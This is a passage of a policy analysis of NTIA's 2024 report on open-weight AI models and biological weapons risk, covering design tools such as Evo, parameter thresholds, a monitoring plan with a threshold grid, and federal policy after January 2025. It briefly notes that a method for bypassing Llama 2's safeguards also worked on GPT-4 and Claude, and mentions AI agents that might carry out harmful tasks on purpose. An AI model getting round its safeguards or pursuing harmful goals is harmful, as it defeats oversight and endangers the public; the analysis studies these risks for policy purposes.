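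Each comparison is reasonable, but together they can hide a biological risk. If a small design tool is as dangerous as a large one, the large one adds no marginal risk, and the small one falls outside the definition. A series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could also add little risk individually but a large amount in total. NTIA warned, however, that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another, and it wanted the government to manage the risks of both open and closed models.

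### The passage on weapons

The *Public Safety* chapter of NTIA's report, which the agency also published as a web page, covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The passage on weapons takes up less than two pages.

NTIA gave two reasons why open weights might make these weapons easier to develop. The first was that people who could not build an advanced model, or get a closed one to answer dangerous questions, can download an open one and fine-tune it on specialized data. The second was that altered models, and instructions for misusing them, can spread without the developer's knowledge.

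Like Sandbrink, NTIA distinguished language models, which mostly pass on already available information, from biological design tools, which can create new information. Its endnote for this distinction quotes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on how soon someone fine-tuned Evo after its release. The quotation is good evidence that developers lose control of open models but has little to do with whether design tools create new information.

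The strongest claim in the passage is that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" over information on the internet. NTIA cited no study for that sentence. In its only endnote there, number 49, NTIA gave Google's AlphaFold as "one counterpoint." AlphaFold can predict the shape of a protein that nobody has studied, which a search engine cannot do. NTIA did not say whether this would help anyone make a weapon, but it conceded in the note that the sentence is too broad if it covers design tools.

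Elsewhere in the passage NTIA relied on the RAND study, which covered only chatbots. NTIA knew that published evaluations of design tools were lacking, because an endnote to its discussion of restrictions quotes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security on this point. The claim was a fair, if overconfident, summary of the mid-2024 evidence on chatbots, but it had almost no support for design tools.

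NTIA was more cautious about future models. It thought that models might be dangerous if they were trained on confidential, proprietary or carefully selected data, or were much better at reasoning in several steps. It also said that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses it shares with closed ones, a risk that comparing individual models would not reveal. For example, a method for bypassing Llama 2's safeguards also worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

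The passage ends by calling for research. NTIA did not know how the danger of altering a future open model would compare with that of bypassing a closed model's safeguards, or how the comparison would change with the model's size and the user's skill. It wanted researchers to study chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately, which it had not done itself. It also wanted them to consider the whole process of making a weapon, including expertise, equipment, materials, motives and existing laws, because knowing how to design a weapon may not be the hardest part.

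### Models too small for the definition

NTIA treated the order's "tens of billions" of parameters as a minimum of 10 billion. That excluded Evo, although NTIA thought it seemed to meet most of the other requirements. Some design tools are even smaller, with only hundreds of millions of parameters.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had raised this problem in its comment. It thought broad design tools might fall within the definition and noted that developers were training them with exponentially more computing power. It therefore applied its recommendations both to the most advanced language models and to broad design tools, whatever their current size.

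NTIA partly agreed with NTI. It wrote that design tools with more than 10 billion parameters were only beginning to appear, but that sufficiently capable ones "of any scale" belonged in the discussion because they might help people create biological and chemical weapons. It did not redefine the scope of its report to include these tools or make a separate recommendation for them.

Parameter counts are also a poor guide to the abilities of language models. NTIA pointed out that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks. It suggested ten factors for deciding which models deserve attention, including size, computing power, the quality and confidentiality of the training data, how hard that data would be to reproduce, the range of tasks a model can perform, its measured abilities, and whether it handles special kinds of information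 such as genetic data. Evo would attract attention on several of these. NTIA gave no formula for combining the factors and expected their importance to vary from case to case.

A broader definition would be harder to enforce. NTIA noted in an endnote that if powerful models become cheap to train, too many people may be able to make them for any rule to work, which favors a narrow definition. But if small models become more capable, a narrow definition will miss dangerous ones. Both problems arise in biology, where university laboratories can build small, specialized tools. A rule covering all of these tools would burden much harmless research, so regulators would need a way to identify the few dangerous ones.

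### Monitoring instead of restriction

NTIA considered three policies: restricting weights, monitoring models while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It said that restricting certain models trained on biological data might make biological weapons harder to develop. But it argued that restrictions would slow safety research, make advanced models harder to examine and drive investment to other countries, whose developers could publish similar models anyway. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

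NTIA also rejected a purely hands-off policy, partly because both amateurs and foreign governments could use an open model that created new biological threats. It chose a three-step monitoring process.

The government would start by collecting evidence. It would support research, including on biological risks, and encourage audits of models, or require them where it had the authority. It would set criteria for which models developers should test before publishing the weights, and make the results public as far as possible. For each risk, officials would choose indicators, a threshold for each, and possible responses.

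They would then evaluate the evidence, partly by tracking what NTIA called the "policymaking runway," the time between the appearance of an ability in a leading closed model and its appearance in an open one. Commenters disagreed about its length:

- The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half.
- Unlearn.AI, a company, estimated six months to a year for models comparable to OpenAI's.
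- Stability AI, which publishes open models, said the gap had once been about 28 months but had fallen to between eight and ten.
- Meta said nobody could give a general estimate.

If a risk crossed its threshold and the marginal risk substantially outweighed the marginal benefit, the government would act. It might allow public access only to hosted versions of certain models, or forbid their release altogether. It could also restrict dangerous materials or datasets instead of the models. NTIA did not examine in detail what legal authority the government had to take these steps.

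NTIA's plan depends on early warning, but the agency acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after developers had released the dangerous models. Its main remedy was to test advanced closed models and use the results to forecast what open models would soon do. This is sensible for language models, because the most capable ones have usually been closed, but it works badly for biological design tools, which developers usually publish openly from the start. A new ability may then appear first in an open model, leaving officials no time to act before its release. They would have to test such tools before publication or judge the danger from the training data, and NTIA did not explain how they would find out about the tools in time.

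They would also need staff and money. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, and much of what it recommended was meant to build that capacity.

### A worked example of a threshold

In an appendix, NTIA gave an example of how an agency might turn evidence into a decision. The risk in the example is that AI lets more people and smaller teams create a weapon, so a malicious person in the United States is more likely to make and use one.

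Evaluators would begin by testing leading open and closed models. Subject-matter experts would judge how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and where that person could get the materials. They would also check whether the model suggests substitutes that are easier to buy. The agency would then consult a grid of possible responses:

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctoral degree |
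|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | Restrict models, materials or fine-tuning | Restrict models, materials or fine-tuning | Restrict models, materials or fine-tuning | Restrict materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Restrict models, materials or fine-tuning | Restrict models, materials or fine-tuning | Restrict models or materials | Restrict materials |
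| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Restrict models, materials or fine-tuning | Restrict models, materials or fine-tuning | Restrict models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Restrict models | Restrict models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

The degrees are in a relevant specialty. "Restrict models" means limiting, for specific classes of model, both open weights and access to closed models. "Restrict fine-tuning" means placing security controls on customers who fine-tune a closed model on certain types of data, such as biological data.

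In NTIA's example, a person with a specialized master's degree can use a language model to make a weapon with materials from a specialty supplier that faces no legal restrictions. The agency should then consider restricting either the relevant models or the materials. If the supplier were heavily regulated, the agency would not need to act on the same person's abilities. If an average person could make the weapon, the agency would consider restricting models even if suppliers were heavily regulated.

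NTIA did not mention synthetic DNA in the example, but the grid is consistent with the argument for synthesis screening. Mandatory screening by DNA providers would move some biological threats to a lower row, where there is less reason to restrict models. Screening and open weights are therefore partly compatible, as long as the screening works and making the weapon still takes advanced training.

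The grid does not cover the danger that NTI and Sandbrink associated with design tools. No cell in the doctoral column includes a restriction on models, because the example concerns the number of people who could make a weapon. NTIA treated sophisticated scientists who create more potent weapons as a separate risk and provided no grid for it. It also used the example to illustrate the process, not to recommend thresholds, and said agencies with the relevant expertise should maintain the actual thresholds.

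### Comparison with what NTI wanted

NTIA quoted the Johns Hopkins comment more than any other biosecurity comment. It appears in endnotes on marginal risk, the loss of control over Evo, Evo's size, uncertainty about the future and the case for restrictions.

NTIA's conclusion was close to the position of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which wanted the government to prepare narrow export controls on models with dangerous biological abilities but not to impose them yet. The Center noted that the Commerce Department, NTIA's parent agency, already had significant authority over exports of software and data that pose biosecurity risks. NTIA listed export controls among possible restrictions. The Center had also asked NTIA to stress that the most severe biological threats should come first, but NTIA did not rank them above the other risks it discussed.

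The report proposed weaker requirements than those NTI endorsed in April 2024. NTI and its three partners wanted both evaluation and synthesis screening to be mandatory. NTIA also favored testing before release, but it left open whether the tests would be mandatory, and it said only that restrictions on physical materials "may be warranted" when models help people make dangerous objects. The two were closer on data, since NTIA also mentioned limiting access to hazardous datasets as a possible measure.

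NTIA's report does not cite NTI, and these similarities do not show that NTI influenced it. The Johns Hopkins Center, one of NTI's partners in April, had already made several of the same points directly to NTIA. The Center's comment cites NTI's 2023 report in a footnote on the progress of design tools, so NTIA had at least an indirect reference to NTI's work.

### Federal policy since January 2025

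When President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, he removed the basis for NTIA's assignment, including the definition that had excluded Evo. NTIA's report had no legal force and depended on other agencies, and in some cases Congress, to carry out its recommendations.

The rescission also put other biosecurity measures in doubt, including the synthesis screening framework that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had issued in April 2024 under a different section of the same order. The framework required federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from providers that screen. In their 2025 submission, Carter and Teran noted that the framework built on voluntary industry commitments and on 2010 government guidance, updated in 2023. The new administration could therefore keep it without endorsing the rest of Biden's AI policy.

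Carter and Teran also asked the administration to elevate the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. NTIA had expected the institute to test leading models before and after deployment, and those tests would have supplied much of the evidence for NTIA's monitoring. Carter and Teran emphasized that the institute did not regulate companies. They valued it because AI developers lacked expertise in virology and molecular biology, and the institute could bring in specialists to make their evaluations meaningful. They also asked for research on AI agents, which might pursue scientific goals in unsafe ways or carry out harmful tasks on purpose, including in laboratories with advanced robotics.

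In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The following month the administration published America's AI Action Plan, which encouraged open-weight models and left the decision to release a model mainly to its developer. On biosecurity, the plan proposed requiring institutions with federal research funding to use DNA providers that screen orders and verify customers, and enforcing that requirement instead of relying on voluntary statements. It also proposed that providers share information about suspicious customers. The plan gave the renamed center a role in evaluating advanced models for national security risks, including biological ones.

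The plan overlapped with NTI's first two priorities, although this does not show that NTI's submission was the reason. It also kept part of NTIA's recommendation, since federal experts would keep testing models. But the administration set no threshold at which test results would lead it to restrict open weights, and it is unclear whether any agency built the system of indicators and responses that NTIA had proposed.
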